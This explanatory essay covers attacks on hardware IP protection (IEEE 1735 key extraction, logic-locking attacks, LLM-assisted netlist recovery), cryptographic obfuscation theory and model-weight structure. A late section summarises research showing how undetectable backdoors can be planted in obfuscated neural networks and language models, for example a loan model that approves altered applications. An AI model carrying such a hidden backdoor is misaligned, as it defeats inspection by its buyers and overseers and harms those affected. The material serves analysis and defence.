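The Intel, Cadence and Lattice tools had no real protection, and analysing them sometimes took less time than installing them. The other three used what their makers call white-box cryptography, which is meant to hide a key inside a decryption routine so that someone who watches every step cannot recover it. Once the team understood the routines, extracting the keys took seconds. Even a perfectly hidden key would not have been enough, because an attacker can copy the whole routine out of the tool and decrypt files with it without learning the key. The team spent the most time on ordinary code obfuscation, which only the Microsemi and Xilinx tools had.

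Tool makers also have limited reason to spend money on protecting cores, because few of them, as Speith and colleagues note, sell cores of their own. According to AMD's *IEEE-1735 Trust Model* (2024), earlier arrangements favoured the tool makers, and the standard aims to put the core author's concerns first. But the author's secrets still depend on how well the tool maker guards its key.

Better encryption would not solve the problem. In 2017, CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, listed cryptographic mistakes in the standard that let an attacker decrypt cores or insert malicious circuits into them. The researchers who found them recommended a stronger type of encryption. Speith and colleagues reply that, whatever the encryption, the tool must hold the decrypted design in memory while working on it. Running the entire tool in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area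 of the processor meant to be unreadable to the computer's owner, would hide the design at that stage but make the tool slower. The tool's output would still be a layout or a bitstream, and both contain the netlist, so at best encryption protects the vendor only as well as selling a plain netlist would.

Getting that netlist can be quite easy. Hutchings, Taylor and Goeders (2024), in *Toward FPGA Intellectual Property (IP) Encryption from Netlist to Bitstream*, report that one version of Vivado hid what the cells of an encrypted core computed but showed enough other information for a user to reconstruct most of the netlist. Public software can also convert a bitstream into a netlist, and new students in their laboratory learned to use it within hours. Both methods recover only the netlist of the core as the buyer configured it. If the vendor encrypted the RTL, a stolen private key exposes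 the RTL itself, with all its parameters. A vendor that sends encrypted RTL therefore risks more than one that sends an encrypted netlist.

Hutchings and colleagues propose keeping part of the core encrypted until the FPGA loads its configuration, so that the buyer's design tool never has the full netlist. Their prototype works with Vivado and an existing family of FPGAs. The approach handles only netlists, limits what the buyer's tools can do with the core, and may leave the types of cells and their connections visible. Unlike the standard method, however, it can withhold part of the core from the buyer.

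### Repairs after 2021

All six tool makers acknowledged the findings and updated their tools or began to. Siemens rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. In October 2022 it released a version with new private keys, a better white-box routine and support for customer-specific keys. It also advised companies that send encrypted designs to customers to have contractual and procedural measures in place. The US cybersecurity agency CISA repeated this advice.

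New keys protect only cores that vendors encrypt after the change, because anyone who has an old private key can still open files already encrypted for it. Changing keys can also stop honest customers from opening cores. In *ADS54J66*, a post on Texas Instruments' support forum, a customer reported that a core encrypted for a 2017 Xilinx key would not open in the 2024 version of Vivado, and asked for a newly encrypted copy.

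IEEE was slower to respond. After the 2017 flaws, it advised companies to secure their supply chains and use licence agreements, but did not change the standard. According to Speith and colleagues, it declined several offers to discuss their attacks and insisted that IEEE 1735 was a "recommended practice" and not a standard. In November 2023, IEEE replaced the old edition with a new one, *Recommended Practice for Encryption and Management of Electronic Design Intellectual Property (IP)* (2023), and it has since authorised work on another. IEEE's public summary of the 2023 edition is almost identical to its summary of the 2014 edition.

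Not all vendors have moved to the new edition. *Version and Other Pragmas* (2025), part of the Vivado manual from AMD, which now owns Xilinx, still specifies the 2014 edition. AMD's *IP Encryption* states that customers need no special licence to use encrypted files, since Vivado decrypts them for any user. Decrypting files for any user is convenient, but it is also the original weakness.

### A key inside the circuit

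Logic locking adds key inputs to a circuit so that it computes correctly only with the right secret key. It is mainly meant to stop the foundry, which must have the complete layout, from making extra chips and selling them itself. The design company programs the key into tamper-resistant memory on each chip after manufacture, so the foundry never receives it.

Suppose a circuit contains one AND gate. The designer replaces it with NAND, which gives the opposite output, and adds an XOR gate with a key input k:

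    original:  y = a AND b
    locked:    y = (a NAND b) XOR k

XOR with 1 flips a signal, so k = 1 restores the AND. If the original gate had been a NAND, the same locked circuit would need k = 0. The foundry can't tell from these gates alone which circuit the designer wanted, because that bit of information is only in the key. (If designers always put an XOR after an unchanged gate, every key bit would be 0 and the lock would be useless.) With 64 such gates there are 2 to the power of 64 possible keys, far too many to try one by one.

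An attacker who can also buy a working chip is in a much better position, because they can observe what the circuit does with the right key even though they can't read the key itself. If the attacker sets a and b to 1, the chip outputs 1. The locked netlist with k = 0 would output 0, so k must be 1.

With more key bits, each answer usually rules out some keys and leaves others. Take an AND gate with a lock on one input and another on its output:

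    y = ((a XOR k1) AND b) XOR k2

| Key (k1, k2) | Output for a=0, b=0 | Output for a=0, b=1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Working chip | 0 | 0 |

The first answer eliminates the two keys with k2 = 1. The second eliminates the key 1, 0, and only the correct key is left. If every answer halved the number of remaining keys, 64 answers would be enough for a 64-bit key. Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, writes the set of keys that remain after t answers as

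    V_t = { K : C(x_i, K) = y_i for i = 1, ..., t }

Here C is the locked circuit, x_i is the input to the chip and y_i is its output. The base-2 logarithm of the size of this set is the number of key bits still unknown.

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik turned this idea into a general attack in 2015. They used a solver to find inputs for which some of the remaining keys would produce different outputs, so that the chip's output each time eliminated at least one key. When no such input exists, all the remaining keys make the circuit behave identically, so any of them unlocks it. According to *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (Sirone and Subramanyan, 2018), this attack defeated every locking scheme known at the time.

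### Locks designed to resist the 2015 attack

Designers responded with locks such as SARLock and Anti-SAT, in which each wrong key corrupts the output for only one input pattern, so an answer from the chip eliminates only one key. Thornton tested this type of lock on a small adder with a 24-bit key, which has about 16.8 million possible values. Trying 300 random inputs eliminated exactly 300 keys.

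This resistance has a drawback, because a chip with the wrong key gives the right answer for nearly every input, so someone selling pirated chips might not bother to find the right key. These locks were also largely separate from the original circuit, and other researchers found ways to remove or bypass them.

Stripped-functionality locking, a later family of methods, dealt with the removal of added locking circuitry by changing the original circuit too. The designer makes the original circuit give the wrong output for a secret input pattern, or for patterns related to it, and adds a second circuit that corrects the error when given the correct key. In the simplest version, the secret pattern is the key. An attacker who removes the second circuit is left with a design that still gives the wrong outputs.

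But the altered circuit has to recognise the secret pattern to give the wrong output for it, so its gates depend on the key. Sirone and Subramanyan used this dependence to defeat 65 of 80 locked test circuits. For 58 of the 65, analysing the netlist alone left a single candidate key, so they needed no working chip. When an analysis leaves several candidates or an uncertain guess, an attacker can use a working chip to find out which key, if any, is correct. Their method for confirming keys succeeded on every circuit they tried, including ones designed to resist the 2015 attack.

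Thornton's more recent measurements suggest that a key's advertised length is a poor guide to its strength. They cover 70 locked circuits from a public collection, mostly with keys of 32 to 128 bits. Thornton fed the circuits random inputs and counted the keys that were still possible. Every lock lost between about 5 and 152 bits of its key. Eleven inputs fully determined one 32-bit key, and 23 determined a 64-bit key. The lock that lost 152 bits had started with 256, so about 104 were still unknown after 31 inputs.

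Some of the remaining keys may work equally well. If two key gates are in series on the same wire, the keys 0, 0 and 1, 1 have the same effect, so the two bits hold only one bit of secret information. In another of Thornton's tests on the adder, 13 of the 24 key bits held no secret information, so an attacker would not need to find them.

These results come from small public circuits without registers. Real chips have registers, and attacks on locks commonly assume that the attacker can set and read them directly. Manufacturers often build in a scan chain, which makes this possible, so that they can test chips after production. They can restrict access to it afterwards, but Pearce, Karri and Tan (2023), in *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security*, warn that someone with the chip and enough time can still get past such restrictions. A lock is probably most useful when the attacker has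 no working chip, for example because the product is not yet on sale or is a military part that never reaches the open market.

### Rearranged circuits and locks without a working chip

Efe and colleagues tested several defences against LOCA, their method for recovering RTL with language models. The attacker had only the netlist, and most of the tests used three circuits of 43, 105 and 882 gates.

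The researchers first tested function-preserving transformations, which change a circuit's structure but not its outputs. They gave signals misleading names, synthesised the circuit again with different settings, moved registers, duplicated flip-flops, and changed the codes for the circuit's internal states. LOCA still recovered readable RTL in 35 of 39 runs, compared with 26 of 30 on the same circuits without protection, so the changes had no visible effect. A safeguard against recognising public designs caused three of the four failures, rather than a failure of analysis.

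The test was small, and a larger one might find some benefit. LOCA also has an advantage here because it proves its answers against the netlist it receives. A rearranged netlist still specifies the circuit completely, so the checker works as well as before. Rearrangement can defeat a cruder attack, as new state codes did when Claude Haiku 5.5 worked from the whole netlist in a single prompt.

Efe and colleagues got a different result when they locked the three circuits with XOR gates and their inverted form, XNOR, using keys of 8 and 16 bits. In all eight runs, LOCA produced RTL that was provably equivalent to the locked circuit, with the key inputs still in it. It never recovered the original, because the netlist didn't specify which key was right.

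The researchers then asked language models to guess the keys. GPT-6.1-sol was right in 69 of 120 replies, and the Claude models in only 6 of 150. A random guess at an 8-bit key has a 1 in 256 chance of being right, so GPT was clearly inferring something from the circuit. It could probably do this because most wrong keys turn a sensible design into a strange one. You can't determine from a single gate whether the designer wanted AND or NAND, but you may be able to from the surrounding circuit. Memory of public designs can't explain all of GPT's success, because it also guessed correctly in 27 of 80 replies on locks added to unpublished designs.

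An attacker without a working chip or the original design cannot tell which guesses are right. Agreement between guesses is a poor guide, since Haiku gave the same wrong key for one circuit in all ten replies. The lock therefore still has some value, particularly if a mistake is expensive. A company about to spend millions of dollars on manufacturing would not want to rely on a key that is right a little more than half the time. But the lock protects the design much less than a secret of 8 or 16 bits would if the rest of the design contained no clues.

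Another type of lock, which keeps the circuit from working until the user enters a particular sequence of inputs after a reset, hid even less. Haiku identified the sequence from the netlist in 52 of 60 replies, although a random sequence would have worked at most once in 14 attempts on one circuit and once in 254 on the others. The added circuit has to recognise the sequence, so its gates must encode it. LOCA recovered readable RTL for these circuits in only 7 of 18 runs, so finding the unlocking sequence can be much easier than rewriting the design in readable form.

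### Gates that look alike

Camouflaging hides what gates compute. The manufacturer builds cells that look the same under a microscope but perform different functions, so someone who photographs a finished chip can trace the wires but can't identify the gates they connect. This helps protect the design from a competitor who buys the chip, but it is little use against the foundry that makes the cells or a customer whose tools need the real functions to simulate a core.

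Efe and colleagues modelled this by giving each type of gate a false label, for example calling every AND gate an OR. They used the 43-gate circuit and assumed that the attacker knew how the defender had synthesised it. Random simulation ruled out all but 379 assignments of functions to labels. LOCA can prove that its RTL matches any one of these assignments, but the proof doesn't show that the assignment is correct.

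The researchers tried the true assignment and eight of the false ones, on the theory that the true design would come out simplest. It did, but by about as much as repeated runs on the same assignment differed from each other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also produced compact RTL from some false assignments, so simplicity is only a hint. The 379 possibilities amount to less than 9 bits of missing information, so the disguise depended on the attacker being unable to check the candidates.

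### What a licence can forbid

These technical measures are meant to stop attackers who are willing to analyse the design. Contracts and law can discourage people from trying. A customer receives a core under a licence, and a foundry receives a layout under a manufacturing agreement, so the owner can impose conditions on both. But someone who buys a finished phone usually has no agreement with the vendor of a core inside it.

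Licences commonly restrict what the customer may make with a design, as Arm's did for its free processor, and how the customer may examine it. The 2014 edition of IEEE 1735 recommended that agreements between tool makers and their users forbid tampering with the tools and reverse engineering them. Speith and colleagues object that someone prepared to steal a design is unlikely to respect a contract, since the theft is already illegal. Their objection holds for a determined thief but less so for an established chip company, which has to sell its products openly and employs engineers who may later work for the vendor or testify in court.

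Where no contract applies, US law gives people fairly wide freedom to reverse engineer chips. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives the owner of a chip's layout (a "mask work") exclusive rights for ten years. Others may still reproduce the layout to teach, analyse or evaluate the ideas in it, including its circuitry and logic flow. They may then use what they learn in their own chip if its layout is original. A competitor who extracts a netlist, works out how it functions and designs a new layout may well be complying with the Act, though patents or copyright could still be an obstacle.

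Similarly, under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering is not in itself an improper way to acquire a trade secret, but breaching a duty to keep a secret confidential or to limit its use is improper. The same analysis of a netlist can therefore be lawful for someone who extracted it from a chip bought in a shop but unlawful for a licensee who agreed not to analyse it.

A company can also be liable for inducing others to break a licence it never signed. Clear Logic used customers' bitstreams for Altera's programmable chips to make compatible replacements. Altera's licence allowed customers to use its design software only for programming Altera's own chips, and in *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005) a federal appeals court upheld a verdict that Clear Logic had induced them to break it. The court also upheld the finding that Clear Logic had infringed the layout of Altera's chips,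 despite its defence of reverse engineering.

Cheaper analysis could also weaken this legal protection. Under the 2016 Act, information counts as a trade secret only if others cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. A design that takes specialists months to recover from a product probably meets that condition. But if anyone who buys the product can download an unencrypted bitstream and recover readable RTL for a few dollars, the vendor may have trouble persuading a court that the design is still a trade secret.

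## What theory says obfuscation can and cannot hide

Rearranging a circuit did little to stop LOCA, but Efe and colleagues tried fairly simple rearrangements, and a more sophisticated method might do much better. Cryptographers have studied the limits of such methods since 2001. Their results apply to programs and circuits, and also to neural networks, because a network on a digital computer is a calculation on bits.

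The idea of obfuscating programs is older than the theory. In the 1976 paper that proposed public-key cryptography, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman imagined a "one-way compiler" that would turn a readable program into an incomprehensible one that does the same thing. They added that the program must be too complicated for anyone to identify from its inputs and outputs. That condition matters at least as much as the compiler to someone selling a circuit or a model.

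### A definition of perfect obfuscation

The standard definition comes from *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a 2001 paper. An obfuscator O takes a circuit C and returns a new circuit O(C) that gives the same output as C for every input. O(C) must be at most polynomially larger than C, which rules out listing the output for every input. It must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone can efficiently compute from O(C), they could also efficiently compute by choosing inputs to C and seeing only the outputs.

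The third condition has a precise form:

    | Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1] | ≤ α(|C|)

A is any efficient attacker that reads the obfuscated circuit and answers a yes-or-no question about it. S is a simulator that is given the size of C but can otherwise only submit inputs to C and receive the outputs. For every A there must be an S that answers "yes" with almost the same probability. The permitted difference, α, must shrink faster than one over any polynomial as the circuit grows, so reading the circuit gives the attacker practically no advantage.

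The definition covers only yes-or-no questions because no obfuscator could meet one that let the attacker output anything. The attacker could simply output O(C) itself, which is a complete working program, while someone with only black-box access to a hard-to-learn function could not produce such a program. So even a perfect obfuscator leaves a design as easy to copy as a plain netlist.

### Why no method works for every program

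Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator meets this definition for all programs. Their proof starts with two small programs that share two secret random strings, a and b, each k bits long:

    C(x) = b if x = a, and 0 otherwise
    D(P) = 1 if P(a) = b, and 0 otherwise

C is a password check that returns a second secret, b, when given the correct password, a. D takes another program P as input and tests whether P returns b when given a.

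An attacker who has both programs, however heavily scrambled, can run D on C and get 1 without understanding either program. If the vendor had replaced C with a program Z that always returns 0, running D on Z would return 0 (unless b happened to be all zeros), so the attacker can tell whether they hold C or Z.

Someone with only black-box access can't tell C from Z. To get anything but 0 from C, they would have to guess a. To get a 1 from D, they would have to submit a program that returns b when given a, which is just as hopeless. They also can't submit C to D, because they have only C's answers and not its code. So the code reveals one bit of information that black-box access does not.

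The definition concerns a single program, so Barak and colleagues join C and D into one, with an extra input bit that selects which runs. The attacker splits the joint program and runs one half on the other. Circuits are harder to handle because they accept inputs of a fixed length, and the obfuscated C may be too long to fit into D. The proof for circuits solves this with pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If one-way functions do not exist, efficient obfuscators cannot exist either, so the conclusion holds in both cases.

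In their full result, Barak and colleagues go beyond the loss of one bit and construct circuits whose entire original source anyone can efficiently recover from any equivalent circuit, but not from black-box access alone. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or makes occasional mistakes.

### One circuit or one model

The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, but some programs may still be possible to obfuscate. Similarly, no software can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but a programmer can easily see that many programs do. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether a restricted class that still contains useful programs can be obfuscated. Unlike the counterexample, an ordinary multiplier or image classifier has no component that takes in other programs and tests them for a hidden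 pair of strings.

A vendor may also need less protection than virtual black-box obfuscation requires. Under that definition, an obfuscator fails if the code reveals any fact that queries do not, however trivial. The vendor of a multiplier may only want to hide how its engineers made it so small, and the failure of virtual black-box obfuscation doesn't show that obfuscated code would reveal this.

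However, if factoring large numbers is hard, as cryptographers widely believe, the theorem holds even for simple circuits with a small fixed number of layers of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, so it closely resembles an artificial neuron. To escape the theorem, a restricted class of circuits would therefore have to exclude some functions because of what they compute, not just because of their depth. The theorem does not settle whether a scheme works for a particular model, so whoever proposes the scheme has to supply separate evidence.

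### Functions that queries give away

The proof depends on a function that is hard to learn from queries. If an attacker can learn a function completely from queries, also having the code makes no difference. Barak and colleagues call such functions "trivially obfuscatable", because the owner can run the learning procedure and publish the program it produces, which contains nothing a customer couldn't have found by querying the function. This meets the strictest definition of obfuscation but gives the owner no protection.

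A linear function is the plainest case:

    f(x1, ..., xn) = c0 + c1·x1 + c2·x2 + ... + cn·xn

An attacker can find every coefficient of a linear function of n inputs with n + 1 queries, by first setting every input to 0 and then setting one input at a time to 1 while the rest stay at 0. For example, if a linear function of two inputs gives the answers 5, 7 and 2, it must be 5 + 2·x1 − 3·x2. Even if the owner hid a linear function of 1,000 inputs among a billion gates, 1,001 queries would still be enough. RTLREX used a similar method on arithmetic circuits.

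A program might check a random 128-bit password and answer only yes or no. Each wrong guess eliminates one of about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. Someone who made a billion guesses a second for a year would have about a 1 in 10^22 chance of finding the password. The code holds a secret that queries almost never reveal, so an obfuscator has something to protect.

Ordinary software already protects password checks. A login system can store a cryptographic hash of the password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse, and compare it with the hash of each guess. As long as the hash function is sound, someone who reads the program learns very little more than someone who only tries passwords. The proof that no obfuscator can protect every program therefore does not rule out useful protection for this function.

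The protection depends on the password being random, because an attacker will find a dictionary word by guessing. A website can lock an account after five wrong guesses, but someone who holds the program can guess as fast as their computers allow. Similarly, a company that ships a model, even a perfectly obfuscated one, lets the customer make unlimited queries that the company cannot see.

Most useful functions lie between these extremes. Nobody can ask a language model every possible question, but an imitator only needs good enough answers to the questions people actually ask, and researchers have measured how close such imitations come. One model can also contain both extremes. If a model answers ordinary questions but behaves differently when the prompt contains one particular randomly chosen 128-bit string, queries could reveal a lot about the ordinary answers but would almost certainly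 miss the other behaviour.

### Hiding which version the author wrote

Because the virtual black box cannot be achieved in general, Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker definitions. Cryptographers have concentrated on one of them, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). In *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, Jain, Lin and Sahai present iO as a way to make the old idea of a one-way compiler precise.

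An obfuscator satisfies iO if, for any two circuits of the same size that give the same output for every input, no efficient attacker can tell which one an obfuscated circuit came from. For example, one circuit might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1, with idle gates added to the smaller one to match their sizes. The guarantee does not cover circuits whose outputs differ on any input.

Indistinguishability obfuscation hides only which of several equivalent circuits was the input, and sometimes that protects very little. An obfuscator could, in principle, search all circuits for the smallest one equivalent to its input, break ties alphabetically, and return the result. The search would take far too long for any sizeable circuit, but the obfuscator would satisfy the indistinguishability condition perfectly, because equivalent inputs would always produce the same output. It would also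 turn a messy netlist of a counter into the smallest possible counter, and a vendor whose secret was a very compact multiplier would publish one at least as compact.

The output of an efficient iO obfuscator reveals no more than any other circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Cryptographers call this more useful guarantee best-possible obfuscation. Let C be the vendor's circuit, and let C' be the most opaque equivalent of the same size that anyone could devise. If an efficient attacker could learn something from O(C) but not from O(C'), they could tell the two apart, which iO rules out. Anyone who holds C' can compute O(C'), so an efficient attacker could also learn from C' whatever O(C) reveals. This last step requires an efficient obfuscator, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the exhaustive search.

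The obfuscated circuit hides how the vendor's trick works if and only if some equivalent circuit of the right size hides it, and the definition doesn't help the vendor find out whether such a circuit exists. The customer can still copy the file and query it without limit, so n + 1 queries are still enough to recover a linear function.

### What indistinguishability obfuscation costs

For about two decades, every proposed construction of iO relied on heuristics or newly invented assumptions. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai based iO on four assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*. A large quantum computer would break their construction, so other researchers are trying, with less success, to build iO from lattice problems, which are thought to resist quantum attacks. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan write in *Obfuscating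 Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (2025) that all the current lattice-based candidates rely on new assumptions, "many of which are known to be broken".

Measurements of the time and storage that obfuscation needs are rare. Some come from Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation that is trying to build a usable lattice-based version. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter about the team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50 GB file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a customer could record its output for every one in a minute or two.

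The team's software also left out parts of the full scheme. In his July slides, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, Suegami explains that the software encrypted a key stored in the program rather than the whole circuit, that the team could not prove one component secure, and that the chosen parameters might be too optimistic. A complete and secure version would presumably need more computing resources.

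Many constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) start from functional encryption, in which a special key lets its holder learn one chosen function of some encrypted data and nothing else. Getting from there to iO used to require running the encryption inside itself again for every input bit. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces this with matrix multiplications, which speed up the step by an estimated factor of at least 2^118 (more than 10^35). The step now accounts for less than 10^-31 percent of the estimated time to run the obfuscated program. Taken at face value, this means that if the improved step took one nanosecond, the whole run would take more than two million times the age of the universe. The paper's June 2026 revision still describes iO as "far from practical".

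A large neural network needs far more than four input bits, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at 17 bits each has 17,000. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes roughly 300 gates, so a network that uses each of a billion weights once per token needs about 300 billion gates to process a single token.

*MachinaIO*, by Sora and Enrico, describes the Machina iO team's plan to avoid obfuscating large programs directly. The main program would run under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Only a small program would need obfuscation, to check a proof that the calculation was correct and then decrypt the result. Such a proof takes more than 10 kilobytes, or about 80,000 bits, but in mid-2025 the team's software could handle only a few input bits. The security proof also requires some parameters to grow on the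 order of 2^L for L input bits, a problem the team has put off until it has a production-level application.

*Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap from PSE, the group that runs the project, scheduled inputs of at least 64 bits for the third quarter and the start of work on proof-checking for the fourth. In *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) argue that the missing pieces are "technically concrete", provided the lattice assumptions hold, and that a single obfuscated circuit could then serve every application. Even so, the owner of a large model would have to run the whole network under homomorphic encryption, which is far slower than ordinary computation.

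Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), who needed iO for a different purpose, reached a similar conclusion. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* presents their circuits for a quantum key that can sign only one message. The scheme needs iO to be secure, but they implemented it without the obfuscation because the overhead was too large. In recent iO constructions, the size of the obfuscated circuit grows only slightly faster than in proportion to the original, but the constant factor can still be enormous.

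Special hardware can make indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) much easier. *HardCODE* (Saha, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a secret key in a tamper-proof device. It reports small overheads and claims the first practical demonstration of iO, on C-17, a standard test circuit with six gates and five inputs. The guarantee depends on nobody extracting the key from the device, whereas ordinary iO is supposed to protect a file that the attacker holds in full.

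There is no known reason why obfuscation must always add this much overhead. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) proves that an efficient and secure scheme must add at least on the order of s / log s gates to a circuit of s gates, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is easy. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 33 million extra gates for a circuit of a billion, or 3%. The theory therefore leaves room for enormous improvement, but that doesn't help a company that wants to protect a model today.

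### Obfuscated networks that hide backdoors

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, consider what would follow if such obfuscation were available for neural networks. They first show that if iO exists for Boolean circuits, neural networks can be obfuscated too, because a network can be converted into a circuit and back. The obfuscated network behaves like the original except for small differences from rounding. The work is entirely theoretical, and they did not obfuscate a real network.

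Their main result concerns a dishonest developer. Suppose a bank hires a consultancy to build a model that decides on loans. The consultancy plants a backdoor that lets it tell a paying customer which small changes to an application, perhaps to the stated salary or address, will guarantee approval. The model behaves normally when the bank tests it on past applications. Earlier work by Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can detect such a backdoor with black-box access alone. The natural remedy is to demand white-box access and examine the weights.

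Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this remedy can fail if the consultancy obfuscates its models. If iO and one-way functions exist, a developer can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test, even with the complete architecture and weights, can distinguish the backdoored network from one that an honest developer trained and then obfuscated. Someone who sees several of the altered applications still cannot work out how to alter a new one. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the attack to language models under an additional assumption about hiding messages in text.

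The theorem applies when the buyer already accepts obfuscated models as normal, so that obfuscation raises no suspicion. It doesn't show that developers can hide backdoors equally well in ordinary weights. But a vendor can have legitimate reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting its methods or the private data that weights can reveal, and the buyer can't tell an honest vendor from a dishonest one by examining the model. The buyer could ask an independent laboratory to inspect the original weights and obfuscate them itself, but the vendor would then have to trust the laboratory with the weights it wanted to keep secret.

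## How far model weights resemble a netlist

The theory in the last section treats a neural network as a circuit. In practice, a network's owner delivers a file of numbers instead of a list of gates. Like a netlist, the file specifies all of the network's behaviour without explaining it, and the owner can rewrite the file without changing any output. But people want different things from a model than from a circuit, and most of those things don't require reading the file.

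### What a weights file contains

Most of the file is large tables of numbers, called matrices. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) lists seven for each layer of a typical language model. Four of them (query, key, value and output) belong to attention, the step that combines information from different parts of the text. The other three (gate, up and down) belong to the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so it has 224 of these matrices, which hold about 6.5 billion weights. Two more tables, which convert tokens to numbers and back, bring the total to 6.7 billion. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 13.5 GB.

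To run the model, software looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes the lists through the layers in order. In each layer it multiplies them by the matrices, applies a few fixed operations, and adds the results to the lists. After the last layer it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, picks the next token, and starts again with that token added to the text. The architecture fixes these steps, so one fairly short program can run any set of weights with the same architecture.

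In one respect a weights file is easier to read than a netlist. A file in the common safetensors format begins with a header that gives the name, dimensions and number type of each matrix. The names usually show which layer and step a matrix belongs to, whereas a vendor who wants an opaque netlist removes such labels. A name may tell you that a matrix produces the queries in layer 12, much as a label may tell you that some gates belong to a chip's arithmetic unit, but it doesn't tell you what the model uses those queries for.

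### From training data to online service

The forms in which a company can keep or deliver a model correspond roughly to those of a circuit.

| Circuit | Neural network | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | Training code and data | The owner's working material, needed to rebuild the product with changes |
| Gate-level netlist | Weights, with the architecture | All of the behaviour, portable, without explanations |
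| Layout | Version compiled for one device | Tied to particular hardware |
| Packaged chip | Online service | The customer submits inputs and sees outputs |

RTL and training code are the weakest match. RTL describes what the circuit does, but training code describes only how to adjust the weights until the outputs fit the data. It doesn't describe the calculation that the finished model will perform, so an equivalence checker would have nothing to compare the weights with. Training also starts from random numbers, so a second run with different ones produces different weights and a somewhat different model.

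A company that delivers only the weights withholds the training data, the rules for filtering it and the training settings. Without these, the customer can't repeat the training with improvements. Weights hide this information in much the same way that a netlist hides a designer's reasons.

The owner of a model offered as an online service has more control over access than the maker of a packaged chip. Anyone who buys a chip can open it, but a customer of an online service never has the weights in any form, and the owner can record the queries, limit their number or close the account. A model stored on a phone is closer to the packaged chip, so some app makers obfuscate the model files.

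### Moving a model to other hardware

A weights file is at least as portable as a netlist of generic gates. The numbers in a safetensors file don't depend on any processor, and people run the same file on Nvidia and AMD graphics chips, Apple laptops and ordinary server processors. Another open format, ONNX, stores the sequence of operations along with the weights, so the receiving program doesn't need to know the architecture in advance.

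Nvidia's compiler TensorRT produces something closer to a layout. It merges steps, picks the fastest routines for a particular graphics chip, and saves the result as an "engine". By default, an engine runs only on the type of chip and the version of TensorRT it was built for. Users can relax both limits, though this sometimes makes the engine slower. The limits are a side effect of optimisation rather than a measure to prevent copying. The engine still has to contain the weights in some form, as a layout contains the connections of the netlist.

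A circuit must produce exactly the same output after it is moved to a new manufacturing process, but a model's outputs often change slightly when it is moved to different hardware. This happens because computers round each result, and different hardware adds the same numbers in a different order. Engineers accept these differences because they are normally too small to matter.

### The same function from different numbers

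A very small network shows how two files with no number in common at any position can compute the same function:

    f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) + 3·max(0, −x + 2)

The network has two units, or neurons. Each multiplies the input x by a weight, adds a constant, and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an outgoing weight and adds the two products.

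For any positive number c, max(0, c·z) equals c·max(0, z). The owner can therefore multiply everything going into a unit by c, divide its outgoing weight by c, and get the same result. Using 4 for the first unit and 2 for the second gives 0.5·max(0, 4x − 4) and 1.5·max(0, −2x + 4). The order of a sum doesn't matter either, so the owner can also swap the units:

    f(x) = 1.5·max(0, −2x + 4) + 0.5·max(0, 4x − 4)

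| Numbers in the file | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| First unit: incoming weight, constant, outgoing weight | 1, −1, 2 | −2, 4, 1.5 |
| Second unit: incoming weight, constant, outgoing weight | −1, 2, 3 | 4, −4, 0.5 |
| Outputs for x = 0, 1.5 and 3 | 6, 2.5, 4 | 6, 2.5, 4 |

All six stored numbers have changed, but the outputs are identical for every x, not only for these three inputs. This is a function-preserving transformation, like those that synthesis tools apply to gates.

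Some quantities, however, are the same in both versions. Multiplying each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight gives 2 and −3. The graph of f also bends at x = 1, where its slope rises by 2, and at x = 2, where the slope rises by 3. These bends and slopes are part of the function, so no rewriting that preserves the function can remove them. Any network of this form with two units that computes f must be one of these two versions with different scaling.

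*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys similar results for larger networks. If the units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, then under known conditions two networks that compute the same function must have the same weights, except for reordering and changes of sign. For networks with one layer of max(0, ·) units, reordering and scaling are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function, unless two units switch on and off at exactly the same inputs. Deeper networks can allow other changes. For example, if a unit always outputs 0, its outgoing weight can have any value.

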